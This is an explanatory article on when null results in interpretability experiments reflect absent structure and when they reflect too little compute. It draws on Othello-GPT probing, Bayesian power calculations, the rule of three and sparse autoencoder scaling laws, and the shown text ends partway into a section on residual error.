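# Scale-bounded negative results in interpretability: absent structure or too little compute

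## What a null result from a small experiment can mean

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the internal computations of neural networks. Researchers look inside a trained network, often a language model, for structure such as a direction that represents a concept or an internal record of the state of a game. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) distinguish two approaches in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Researchers can break the network into components and then work out what each one does, or they can start from a concept and look for the components that correspond to it, and either approach can fail to find anything.

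A null result means that an experiment did not detect the structure it looked for. Because compute is expensive, many interpretability experiments use small networks or modest amounts of data, so a null result may mean either that the structure is absent or that the experiment was too small to detect it. This ambiguity is an old problem in medical statistics, and it matters more as interpretability tightens its standards. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, points to recent calls for claims that are both falsifiable and reproducible. A null result with no stated scale is hard to falsify, because its defenders can always dismiss a later positive finding as a different experiment. A scale-bounded null, a descriptive phrase and not yet a settled term, is a null result whose conclusion applies only to the scales at which the experiment could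 demonstrably have found the structure.

### Activations, features and instruments

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each token and each layer, it computes a vector of internal values called the activation. Each number in the vector is a neuron. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents in its activations, such as being written in French. Sharkey and colleagues review evidence that single neurons respond to several kinds of feature at once. Much current work therefore assumes that a feature corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, which may involve many neurons.

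An instrument is whatever tool reads the network, and two kinds matter most here. A linear probe takes an activation *x* and computes a weighted sum of its entries for each possible answer ("French", "not French"), then picks the answer with the highest sum. Somebody has to name the concept and supply labelled examples, from which the probe learns its weights. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It learns a dictionary of directions *d*₁, …, *d*ₘ and rebuilds each activation as

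*x* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₘ*d*ₘ,

under pressure to keep all but a few of the coefficients *f* at zero for any one token. The number *m* is the dictionary size. A researcher then reads the passages on which a given entry is active and tries to say what they have in common. With a probe, a null means a score no better than some baseline; with a sparse autoencoder, it usually means that no entry in the dictionary matches the concept.

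### Four budgets

When researchers call an experiment "small", they may be referring to any of four quantities, and work on the network Othello-GPT illustrates all four. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained the network to predict legal moves in Othello, a game in which two players place black and white discs on an 8×8 board and flip each other's discs. The network saw only lists of moves, never a board. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, later trained new probes on the same network.

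| Budget | What it limits | Value for Othello-GPT |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters of the studied model | Which structures the network has room for | 8 layers of width 512, roughly 25 million parameters |
| Training tokens of the studied model | Which structures the network has had the chance to learn | 20 million games of at most 60 moves, so up to 1.2 billion distinct tokens |
| Training tokens and size of the instrument | Whether the instrument can learn to read the structure | 3.5 million games for the later linear probes, each with about 98,000 weights |
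| Evaluation examples | How small a difference, or how rare an event, the test can register | 1,000 held-out games for the later probes |

Increasing one resource in an experiment, such as the size of the probe, does not make up for a shortage of another, such as the network's training data. Li and colleagues also trained a copy of the network on about 112,000 championship games instead of the 20 million random ones. Their best nonlinear probe misread 9.4% of the tiles in that copy, compared with 1.7% in the network with the larger training set, and a bigger probe would be unlikely to recover what the copy had not learned. Championship games differ from random games in kind as well as in number, so the comparison is not clean, but it shows why "we used more data" is an incomplete description of an experiment unless it specifies which part of the experiment the data was for.

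### Four explanations of the same null

Suppose that a probe for some property fails. At least four states of affairs would produce that result:

- The structure is absent at any scale. No network of this kind represents the property, however large it grows.
- The structure is absent from this network but forms in larger or longer-trained ones. The instrument has reported correctly on the network in front of it, and the mistake lies in generalising.
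- The structure is present, but the instrument had too little data or capacity. The probe saw too few labelled examples to tell signal from noise, or the dictionary had no entry to spare for a rare feature.
- The structure is present in a form that the instrument cannot read at any budget. Extra data only makes the failure more precise.

All four cases can produce the same score, but the sensible next step is different in each: stopping, training a bigger network, training a bigger instrument, or changing the instrument. Structure in a form the instrument can't read is probably the easiest case to overlook, because an experimenter who suspects a weak result will naturally try more data, which doesn't help here.

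### Othello-GPT and the wrong pair of labels

Li and colleagues tested whether Othello-GPT represented the state of the board by training linear probes to classify each tile as black, white or empty. The best of these got 20.4% of tiles wrong. Linear probes on a randomly initialised network got about 27 to 29% wrong, so training the network had lowered the error very little. Probes with one hidden layer, which can combine their inputs nonlinearly, reduced the error to 1.7%. Their error stayed above 25% on the random network, so they were unlikely to be computing the board state themselves. Given the evidence they had, Li and colleagues reasonably concluded that if the network represented the board, the representation did not have a simple linear form.

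That conclusion was also too strong. Nanda and colleagues kept the linear probe but changed each disc's label from "black" or "white" to "mine" (the player about to move) or "yours" (the opponent). Accuracy had never passed 75.0% at any layer with the old labels, but with the new ones it began at 90.9% and rose to 99.6% in later layers.

The change of labels matters so much because a linear probe cannot multiply two features. Let *s* be +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let *t* be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The colour of the disc is then the product *c* = *s*·*t*, with +1 for black. Suppose the network stores *s* along one direction and *t* along another. Whatever weights *a* and *b* a linear probe learns, it can form only the sum *a*·*s* + *b*·*t*. That sum is *a* + *b* or −(*a* + *b*) for a black disc, and *a* − *b*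 or −(*a* − *b*) for a white one. Both pairs of values are symmetric about zero, so no threshold separates the colours. Training the linear probe on more games would not help, but a probe with a hidden layer can compute the product.

This picture simplifies the real network, but it fits the scores fairly well. About 53% of the tiles in Li and colleagues' data were empty. A probe that identified every empty tile and guessed the colour of the rest at random would score 53 + 47/2, or about 76%. The two groups' colour probes scored about 80% and 75%, which suggests that they had learned which tiles were occupied and little else.

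Data was clearly not the constraint, since the probes of Nanda and colleagues had 3.5 million games to learn from and converged after about 100,000 samples. The new representation was not a by-product of probing either. When Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations to flip a disc, the network's predicted moves followed the altered board, with an average of 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 when they left the activations alone. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extends this work to seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and reports up to 99% accuracy in recovering the board layout with an unsupervised method. The board representation is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of one network.

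Nanda and colleagues conclude that probing risks "projecting our preconceptions". Black and white are the obvious categories for a person looking at a board, but not for a network that must predict the next legal move for whichever side is playing. The researchers were also lucky that the nonlinear probe had already shown that the information was there, a hint that most null results lack.

### How far a null should move belief

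An experiment's power is the probability that it detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Its false-positive rate, α, is the probability that it reports an effect when none exists.

False positives are a real problem in this field. In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) tried to predict the properties that people associate with words from the word vectors of the language model BERT. On one standard set of words, the predictions scored 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they replaced the real properties with random assignments that preserved only how sparse the data was, the score was still 0.10, against 0.01 for pure noise. An experimenter who used pure noise as the baseline would have wrongly concluded that BERT had knowledge of the random properties.

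Bayes' rule turns power and α into a verdict on a null. Let π be the prior probability that the structure is present. A null occurs with probability 1 − α if the structure is absent and 1 − power if it is present, so

P(absent | null) = (1 − π)(1 − α) / [(1 − π)(1 − α) + π(1 − power)].

If π = 0.5 and α = 0.05, the probability of absence after a null result is 0.475 / (0.475 + 0.4), or about 0.54, when the power is 0.2. When the power is 0.95, it is 0.475 / (0.475 + 0.025), or 0.95. The same null result therefore raises the probability of absence by four percentage points in the weak experiment and by forty-five in the strong one.

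| Power | P(absent \| null), prior of presence 0.5 | P(absent \| null), prior of presence 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.12 |
| 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.17 |
| 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.68 |

The right-hand column is for structure that theory or earlier work makes likely. For such structure, a null result leaves about a one-in-three chance that it exists, even with a power of 0.95.

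A null multiplies the odds of absence by (1 − α)/(1 − power), which is 1.19 for the weak experiment above and 19 for the strong one. When power is no higher than the false-positive rate, the multiplier is at most 1 and the null does not support absence. In *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (1995), Altman and Bland describe a trial of two treatments for variceal bleeding that enrolled 100 patients, although a calculation had shown that it needed 1,800. The trial had a 5% chance of reaching statistical significance if the difference its designers cared about existed. At the conventional threshold, a trial of two identical treatments would also reach significance 5% of the time. The null was therefore no evidence against that difference, yet the investigators concluded that the treatments were equally effective. Their confidence interval allowed for differences in cure rate of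 up to 20 percentage points.

Several weak nulls together are less evidence of absence than one might expect. Five independent nulls at a power of 0.2 raise the probability of absence from 0.5 to only about 0.70, and five runs of the same probe on the same activations are not independent, because they share any flaws in the probe. Counting nulls can even lead to the wrong conclusion. In 1995, Altman and Bland described 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after heart attacks. Only five reached significance, but the pooled data showed a 22% reduction in mortality. Altman and Bland recommend looking at the size of the association and its confidence interval rather than just reporting "not significant". Their 2004 paper, *Confidence intervals illuminate absence of evidence*, criticises a study that had declared an operation ineffective although its interval was compatible with an 18% absolute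 reduction in risk.

The formula is easy to misapply in interpretability because "power" always refers to a particular form of the structure. If the prior is still 0.5, but 0.1 of that belongs to forms the instrument cannot read, as with black and white in Othello-GPT, the chance of a detection for those forms is just the false-positive rate. With a power of 0.95 for the readable forms, a null now gives a probability of absence of 0.475 / (0.475 + 0.02 + 0.095), or about 0.81, compared with 0.95 in the simpler calculation. Raising the power for readable forms to 1 increases this only to 0.83, and a larger budget cannot raise it further without a different instrument. A null from a single network also cannot distinguish "absent everywhere" from "absent here", since it is equally likely under both.

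Absence of evidence is evidence of absence, despite the popular slogan to the contrary. The prior probability of a hypothesis is a weighted average of its probability after a detection and its probability after a null, so if a detection would raise it, a null must lower it. The slogan is right only in that the drop may be tiny. The usual illustration is the fossil record. Common ancestry implies that intermediate organisms once lived, but organisms rarely fossilise. If the chance of finding an intermediate fossil is 1% when the intermediates existed and zero when they did not, a failure to find one multiplies the odds against common ancestry by only 1/0.99. An essay on the website Read the Sequences uses the term fallacy of "gaps in the fossil record" for treating such a failure as stronger evidence than it is.

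Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, objects that this probabilistic account does not fit what scientists of the deep past do. They appeal to missing evidence even when nobody much expected to find any, and Brewer thinks they are entitled to, because doing so gives them a way to investigate the auxiliary hypotheses around the main one. This seems right about the use of a weak null. A failed probe is a good reason to ask whether the labels, the layer or the training data were at fault, but that does not mean the failure has made the structure much less likely to exist.

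### Zero occurrences in *n* trials

Some null results are counts. For example, a researcher might read 1,000 passages on which a dictionary entry is active and find none about the topic in question. This puts an upper limit on the rate of such passages, but the rate could still be above zero.

If each of *n* independent trials has probability *p* of showing the event, the probability of seeing none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this equals 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3, and since ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For the 1,000 passages, the bound is 0.3%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule to surgeons with no recorded complications, and gives it for *n* above 30. At *n* =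 10, the rule gives 30%, while the exact bound is 26%.

The derivation assumes that trials are independent, and in text they rarely are. Tokens in one document share a topic, an author and a language, so a million tokens from 500 documents are not a million independent trials. If the event tends to occur throughout a document or not at all, *n* is nearer 500, and the bound is 0.6% of documents rather than 3 in a million tokens. The trials must also come from the population that the conclusion is about, so a null result on 1,000 news passages does not limit how often the event could occur in computer code.

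Imperfect detection also loosens the bound. If the instrument detects only a fraction *q* of true occurrences, the zero count bounds *pq*, and the bound on *p* becomes 3/(*nq*). At *q* = 0.2, this is five times as loose as with perfect detection.

The rule can mislead even when its assumptions hold, because it ignores prior knowledge. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss a new X-ray contrast agent that had caused no serious reaction in 167 patients. The rule gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the risk, but the old agent had a known risk of 0.15%, and few people would have expected the new one to be ten times worse. With a prior centred on the old agent's risk, the 95% upper point drops to 0.11%.

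The same authors warn against using the bound in further calculations. The newborn daughter of one of them tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder, in a screening programme that had produced about 13,000 correct negatives and no false positives. The rule of three puts the false-positive rate at no more than 3/13,000. Using this cautious bound in Bayes' rule gives a probability of just under 2% that the child had the disorder. This understates the risk, because the average false-positive rate implied by everything known about the test gives about 5%.

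The rule also applies when every trial succeeds. If an instrument detects the structure in all of *n* independent positive controls (cases where the experimenter knows it is there), the 95% lower bound on its power for cases of that kind is about 1 − 3/*n*. Twenty controls without a miss therefore support a power of at least about 0.85. Supporting a power of 0.95, as in the strong experiment above, takes about sixty controls without a miss.

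## How many tokens and how large a dictionary a sparse autoencoder needs

When a search of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds no dictionary entry for a concept, the SAE may have failed to learn a feature that the network has, because it was trained on too little text or its dictionary was too small. Judging how likely this is requires knowing how an SAE learns and at what stages it can lose a feature.

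### Where training loses features

To train a sparse autoencoder, a researcher runs text through the model being studied, records the activation at one layer for every token, and often stores these activations in a buffer. If none of the text mentions a certain chemical element, no activation in the buffer contains a feature for that element, and the autoencoder cannot learn it by training longer on the same buffer.

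The SAE then works through the activations in batches. For each dictionary entry, it takes a weighted sum of the values in the activation *x*, adds a constant, and sets the result to zero if it is negative. The outcome is that entry's coefficient *f*ᵢ, and the weighted sum of all the entries (plus a fixed offset) is the rebuilt activation *x̂*. Researchers call each entry a latent. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet to minimise the average over tokens of

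|*x* − *x̂*|² + λ(*f*₁|*d*₁| + … + *f*ₘ|*d*ₘ|).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes every active latent, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) uses a design called TopK, which keeps only the *k* largest coefficients on each token and so needs no second term. In either design, the reconstruction error adjusts a latent's weights only on tokens where the latent is active. A feature that occurs ten times in the buffer therefore gives the SAE very few distinct examples from which to learn the feature's direction, and the SAE may never learn it.

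A feature can occur often enough in the training data to be learned and still have no latent if the dictionary is too small. Because the loss is an average over tokens, a latent for a feature that occurs once in a thousand tokens reduces the loss far more than one for an equally strong feature that occurs once in ten million. When the network has more features than the SAE has latents, the rare features tend to have no latent.

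### The chance that a feature never occurs in the data

The risk that a feature is missing from the buffer is easy to calculate in an idealised case. If a feature occurs on a fraction *p* of tokens, and the buffer holds *U* independent activations, the probability that the feature is absent from all of them is

(1 − *p*)ᵁ ≈ *e*^(−*pU*).

Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) use this formula to motivate their experiments in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, but warn that it guarantees nothing about real buffers, because activations from the same context are correlated. The rule of three comes from the same formula, solved for *p* instead of *U*. For a 95% chance of at least one occurrence, *U* must be about 3/*p*.

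Assuming that the feature comes in runs roughly accounts for correlation. A feature for a rare disease, for example, might be active on twenty tokens of the one article about the disease and absent from nearly every other document. If the overall frequency is still 1 in 10 million tokens, runs begin only once in 200 million tokens, so *p* in the formula falls by a factor of twenty.

| Activations in the buffer | Expected occurrences at *p* = 1 in 10 million | Chance of none, independent tokens | Chance of none, runs of twenty tokens |
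|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| 20 million | 2 | 0.14 | 0.90 |
| 128 million | 12.8 | 0.000003 | 0.53 |

A buffer of 128 million activations is almost certain to include the feature if tokens are independent, but only slightly more likely than not if the feature occurs in runs of twenty. Researchers looking for a particular concept can skip the formula and count how many times it occurs in the training text and in how many documents.

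The text must also contain the concept many times, because an activation is a sum of many features and a single example doesn't show which part of the sum belongs to which feature. Suppose 32 features are active on each token, all equally strong and at right angles to one another, and the 31 that accompany the rare feature are different every time it occurs. Averaging *n* activations that contain the rare feature then gives a vector whose cosine similarity to the true direction is 1/√(1 + 31/*n*), where 1 means a perfect match. One occurrence gives 0.18. The 13 or so occurrences expected in 128 million tokens give about 0.54, and reaching 0.95 takes about 290 occurrences, or 2.9 billion tokens at this frequency.

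This calculation is only a guide to the order of magnitude. An SAE that has already learned the companions can subtract them, which should reduce the number of examples it needs. But the SAE has no labels showing which tokens contain the rare feature, and if all the examples come from one article, the companions repeat and averaging does not remove them.

### A small sweep over training samples

Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, tested how much training data an SAE needs on GPT-2 small. They trained SAEs with 46,080 latents on 50,000 to 800,000 samples of 1,024 tokens each, and measured how much the network's predictions worsened when the SAE's reconstruction replaced the real activation. For a standard SAE, 50,000 samples (51 million tokens) were clearly too few, but the results hardly differed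 between 200,000, 400,000 and 800,000 samples (roughly 205 to 819 million tokens).

Braun and colleagues also trained "end-to-end" SAEs, which are trained to preserve the network's output instead of rebuilding its activation. On the same layer of the same network, these were still improving at 800,000 samples, though by less each time. A variant that also tried to match the activations of later layers stopped improving at 400,000 samples. A token budget that is large enough for one training objective may therefore be too small for another.

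Braun and colleagues streamed fresh text throughout, so their longer runs had both more distinct activations and more training steps. A short run could have failed for lack of either. The distinction matters for rare features, because extra training on the same activations can help the SAE fit a feature it has already seen, but not one that never occurred in them.

### Separating distinct data from repeated training

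Koriagin and colleagues varied the two quantities separately. They wanted to save disk space, because storing 1.28 billion activations from Llama-3.1 8B takes 9.54 tebibytes. So they asked whether they could store a smaller buffer and train on it repeatedly without making the SAE worse.

They trained SAEs on the model's layer 15 activations on FineWeb, a collection of web pages. The SAEs used BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that keeps 32 latents active per token on average. The dictionaries had about 16,000, 32,000, 64,000 or 128,000 latents, and the total training budget, counting repeats, was 128 million, 640 million or 1.28 billion tokens. For each combination they tried eight buffer sizes, for a total of 96 runs. The largest buffer held the full budget, so every activation was new, and the smallest held 1/128 of it, so the SAE trained on each activation 128 times.

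They scored each run on a million held-out tokens by its explained variance (EV), the share of variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures. EV rose steeply as small buffers grew, then levelled off. With the smallest dictionary and a budget of 128 million tokens, EV rose from 0.580 with a million distinct activations to 0.639 with 128 million. With a million distinct activations, the dictionaries of 32,000 and 64,000 latents scored 0.587 and 0.586, so quadrupling the number of latents barely raised EV when the data was so limited.

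The table gives the best EV for each dictionary and budget, followed by the range of buffer sizes in which the curve levelled off. Each range runs from the smallest tested buffer with an EV within 0.005 of the curve's best to the next size tested.

| Dictionary size | 128M training tokens | 640M training tokens | 1.28B training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16k | 0.639 (8M–16M) | 0.652 (20M–40M) | 0.653 (20M–40M) |
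| 32k | 0.661 (16M–32M) | 0.680 (40M–80M) | 0.681 (40M–80M) |
| 64k | 0.665 (16M–32M) | 0.700 (80M–160M) | 0.703 (80M–160M) |
| 128k | 0.673 (16M–32M) | 0.711 (80M–160M) | 0.720 (160M–320M) |

At the largest budget, the buffer an SAE needs doubles each time the dictionary doubles. The lower figures come to roughly 1,200 distinct activations per latent at every dictionary size. For the three smaller dictionaries, raising the budget from 640 million to 1.28 billion tokens did not change the required buffer. Once these dictionaries had enough distinct activations, the additional training could repeat them.

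A small training budget can hide the benefit of a larger dictionary. With 128 million training tokens (left-hand column), going from 32,000 to 64,000 latents raises EV by only 0.004, which is below Koriagin and colleagues' tolerance for treating two scores as equal. An experimenter who stopped there would reasonably report that a larger dictionary made no difference. With ten times the training, the same change raises EV by 0.022. In the left-hand column, the 128,000-latent dictionary also appears to need only 16 million distinct activations, a tenth of the figure on the right. It appears to need so few because "enough" is judged against the best score on the same curve, and every run on that curve was undertrained.

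### The fitted scaling law

To summarise the 96 runs, Koriagin and colleagues converted distinct and repeated data into a single effective amount. If the SAE sees each of *U* activations once and then *R* more times, where *R* = *N*/*U* − 1 and *N* is the total training budget, the effective number of activations is

*N*ₑ = *U*[1 + ρ(1 − *e*^(−*R*/ρ))].

The constant ρ sets how quickly repeats lose their value. When *R* is much smaller than ρ, a repeat is worth nearly as much as a new activation. When *R* is much larger, further repeats add almost nothing, and *N*ₑ stays close to *U*(1 + ρ). The predicted score for a dictionary of size *m* is then

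EV = 0.760 − 0.328 *m*^(−0.486) − 0.440 *N*ₑ^(−0.477), with ρ = 103.3 *m*^(−0.526).

These constants reproduce the measured scores when *m* is in thousands of latents and *N*ₑ is in millions of activations. The second term penalizes a finite dictionary, and the third penalizes limited data. The value of ρ is about 24 for the smallest dictionary and 8 for the largest, so repeats help larger dictionaries less.

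For example, if the 128,000-latent dictionary is trained on 1.28 billion tokens with a buffer of 10 million activations, the SAE makes 128 passes through the buffer. The effective amount of data is only about 90 million activations, and the predicted EV is 0.68. With a buffer of 160 million activations and eight passes, the effective amount is about 900 million and the predicted EV rises to 0.71, almost as high as with entirely fresh data.

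The law fits well on average, with a root-mean-square error of 0.0048. When fitted to only the smallest and largest token budgets, it predicted the 640-million-token runs to within 0.0031. It was less successful at predicting a wider dictionary from narrower ones. When fitted to the three smaller dictionaries, it predicted the 128,000-latent dictionary accurately at 1.28 billion training tokens, but less accurately at smaller budgets, where that dictionary had not finished training. Errors within the fitted data were also concentrated at the smallest budget, where they reached 0.0081 for the largest dictionary, above the 0.005 tolerance used to decide whether a buffer is large enough.

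The law's predictions are worst for short runs and wide dictionaries. People who have only enough compute for short runs are also the most likely to want to extrapolate to a wide dictionary.

The main grid also has only one training run per setting and no error bars, so we can't tell from it how much the scores would vary with a different random seed. The large trends are consistent enough that they are unlikely to be due to chance, but a difference of 0.004 between two single runs could be, and so could the exact buffer size at which a curve crosses the 0.005 line. The recommended buffer size also depends heavily on the tolerance chosen. Koriagin and colleagues show that at 640 million training tokens, the buffer recommended for the largest dictionary is 40 million activations with a tolerance of 0.010, 80 million with 0.005, and 160 million with 0.0025.

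The levelling off seems fairly general. Koriagin and colleagues saw it at layers 5, 15 and 25 of the Llama model, in three sizes of Qwen3, with two other SAE designs, and on mathematical text and Python code. These checks all used one dictionary size, about 32,000 latents, so they do not test whether the relationship between dictionary size and data holds in other networks.

### Why explained variance can miss rare features

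Training 16,000 latents on 20 million repeated activations, as the table might suggest, may be fine for someone who wants good reconstruction with little compute, but it can seriously mislead someone looking for a rare feature.

Repeating data has no effect on coverage. If a feature occurs once in ten million tokens, a buffer of 20 million independent activations lacks it with probability 0.14, whether training makes one pass over the buffer or sixty-four. In the scaling law, repeats do raise the effective amount of data. This quantity measures how much repeated training improves the fit to features already in the buffer, and Koriagin and colleagues state that it is not a count of features.

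A plateau in EV also doesn't show that the SAE found the rare features, because they contribute almost nothing to EV. If 32 equally strong features are active on each token, a feature that occurs on one token in ten million accounts for about three billionths of the total variance. An SAE could miss 1.6 million features of that frequency and its EV would fall by only 0.005. A test set of a million tokens has about a 90% chance of not containing any given feature this rare, so in most cases the score would be the same whether or not the SAE had learned the feature.

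Averages per latent are misleading for the same reason. In the buffer of 160 million activations that is enough for the largest dictionary, a latent is active on about 39,000 distinct activations on average, but the one-in-ten-million feature occurs only about 16 times.

Koriagin and colleagues also ran 24 of their SAEs through SAEBench, a set of tests closer to what researchers want from an SAE. In one, a language model writes a description of each latent and then uses it to predict where the latent is active. These scores stayed high throughout, though the two larger dictionaries tested needed 160 million distinct activations to come close to their best score, compared with 40 and 80 million to come close to their best EV. Accuracy at predicting labelled concepts from latents barely changed with buffer size, perhaps because the concepts in the test were common enough for even the small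 buffers to cover. These tests don't check for rare features, which would require a list of rare concepts and a search for each one.

### Scaling laws for dictionary size

Much of what researchers know about dictionary size comes from two projects of 2024. Both studied models that are now several generations old.

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained SAEs on GPT-2 small and GPT-4, including one with 16 million latents trained on 40 billion tokens. They measured how many tokens an SAE needed before it stopped improving. This number grew roughly as *m*^0.6 for GPT-2 small and *m*^0.65 for GPT-4, where *m* is the number of latents. At the GPT-4 rate, a dictionary ten times as large needs about 4.5 times as many tokens, so each latent gets less than half as much data. Gao and colleagues note that this cannot continue indefinitely, because the data per latent would approach zero.

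For SAEs trained to convergence on GPT-4, they fitted the reconstruction error as

error = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln *k* − 0.017 ln *m* − 0.042 ln *k* ln *m*) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln *k*),

where *k* is the number of latents active per token and an error of 1 means doing no better than guessing the average activation. With *k* = 32, this simplifies to about 1.49 *m*^(−0.163) + 0.20. Each doubling of the dictionary reduces the first part by about 11% and has no effect on the second. At 16 million latents, the formula gives 0.10 for the first part, so two thirds of the remaining error would survive any increase in dictionary size. The law of Koriagin and colleagues, fitted to a different network at the same sparsity, has a similar floor: an EV that cannot exceed 0.760 leaves 24% of the variance unexplained.

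A dictionary size that worked for one network may also be too small for a larger one. Gao and colleagues found that with *k* held fixed, larger models needed more latents to reach the same error. This is especially a risk when a researcher develops an experiment on a small model and then applies it to a large one without enlarging the SAE.

Gao and colleagues also looked for known concepts directly, by measuring how well the single best latent could predict the answer in each of 61 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as identifying the sentiment or language of a text. On GPT-2 small, the scores generally improved as dictionaries grew. This measure is more relevant to a search for a feature than reconstruction error is, but they acknowledge that it depends on strong assumptions about which features are natural.

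Templeton and colleagues compared three SAEs trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. They report that the less often a concept occurs, the larger a dictionary generally must be to include a feature for it. Within groups of related concepts, such as chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, the more common members tended to get a latent first. If this holds for other networks, a search for a rare concept in a small dictionary will fail because the dictionary is too small, and the null result is very weak evidence that the network doesn't represent the concept.

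### Latents that die, split or absorb one another

An SAE often has fewer working latents than its stated size, because some are dead, meaning they have stopped activating on any input. In the three SAEs of Templeton and colleagues, from smallest to largest, about 2%, 35% and 65% of the latents were dead. The largest dictionary was 32 times the size of the smallest but had only about 11 times as many working latents, roughly 12 million. Gao and colleagues saw as many as 90% of latents die without preventive measures. They reduced this to 7% in their largest SAE by initializing each latent's encoder weights to match its decoder weights, and by adding a loss term that trained dead latents to reconstruct whatever the active ones had missed.

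Whether a latent counts as dead depends on how many tokens are checked. Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it was not active on any of 10 million tokens, whereas Braun and colleagues used 500,000. A latent that had correctly learned a feature occurring on average once in ten million tokens would be classed as dead with probability 0.37 by the first definition and 0.95 by the second. A researcher who deletes dead latents before searching a dictionary could therefore delete the latent they hoped to find.

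Adding latents can also make a concept harder to find. In feature splitting, a larger and sparser dictionary replaces one general latent with several specific ones. Braun and colleagues found separate latents in a standard SAE for the word "by" in phrases such as "led by", "stop by" and "killed by", while their end-to-end SAE had latents that covered a broader range of contexts. They point out that a large enough dictionary could store every data point as its own entry. Someone looking for one latent that is active on every "by" would find it in the coarse dictionary but not in the fine one, even though the fine one contains the information.

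Absorption produces a similar result, but its cause is harder to see. A latent for words that begin with S may stay inactive on "snake" because a latent for snakes already includes that information. The general latent then seems to represent its concept, but with unexplained gaps. More data does not reliably fix this. In the tests by Koriagin and colleagues, absorption in the dictionaries of 32,000 and 64,000 latents rose with the number of distinct activations, while reconstruction improved. A search that allows for combinations of latents is therefore safer than one that requires a single match.

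### Feature manifolds and latents that discover nothing new

More latents will reveal rarer features only if the SAE uses them to represent new features. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) explores how this assumption could fail.

"Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds" treats SAE training as an allocation problem. Feature *i* occurs with frequency *p*ᵢ, the SAE gives it *n*ᵢ latents, and the loss on that feature is *L*ᵢ(*n*ᵢ). The best allocation of the SAE's *m* latents minimises the sum of *p*ᵢ*L*ᵢ(*n*ᵢ). If every feature is simply on or off, one latent removes nearly all the loss that can be removed and a second adds nothing. The best allocation therefore gives one latent to each of the *m* most common features. This agrees with Templeton and colleagues' finding that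 an SAE is more likely to have a feature for a concept that appears often in the training data.

Some features may be manifolds, meaning they have several dimensions and their values form a shape such as a circle. A network might arrange the days of the week this way. When Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on points from a circle, adding latents kept reducing the loss slightly because each latent could cover a shorter arc, and these gains could continue for dozens of latents. If a manifold is common enough, covering it in finer detail can reduce the total loss more than learning a rare new feature.

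How the number of discovered features grows with dictionary size depends on two rates. Suppose the *i*-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to *i*^−(1+*r*), and the loss on a feature with *n* latents is proportional to *n*^(−*t*). A larger *r* means frequencies fall off faster, and a larger *t* means the benefit of adding latents to the same feature manifold shrinks faster. If *t* is greater than *r*, the number of discovered features grows in proportion to *m*, the number of latents in the dictionary. If *t* is less than *r*, it grows only as *m*^((1+*t*)/(1+*r*)), so the ratio of discovered features to latents shrinks toward zero.

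With *r* = 0.5 and *t* = 0.05, for example, a dictionary ten times as large discovers only five times as many features. To reach features ten times as rare, the dictionary must grow about ninefold, compared with 4.6-fold if every feature were on or off. In one simulation, Michaud and colleagues made just the most common feature a manifold, and an SAE with 100 million latents discovered only about 3 million features.

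They leave open whether real SAEs behave this way, because nobody knows the true values of *r* or *t*. Their estimate of *r* from public SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 model is shaky. They measured how quickly the activity of latents falls with rank and inferred that *r* is about 0.5 to 0.7. But the exponents they measured were −0.57 and −0.74, and their own formula sets the exponent equal to −(1 + *r*), so *r* would have to be negative.

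The evidence on *t* is mostly reassuring. In the bad case, hollow spheres in many dimensions, the loss kept falling up to at least 10,000 latents. When the examples also varied in strength, which Michaud and colleagues think is more realistic, the loss levelled off after about two latents per dimension. They also checked the Gemma 2 SAEs for latents that point in almost the same direction, as latents covering one small manifold should, and found few. In one SAE where they examined the closest pairs, the neighbour of each such latent was dead. The manifold problem therefore seems to be a possible, but not yet established, reason why a larger dictionary still fails to find a concept.

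### Error that remains in larger dictionaries

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) argue in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* that only part of the variance an SAE leaves unexplained comes from features that don't yet have a latent.

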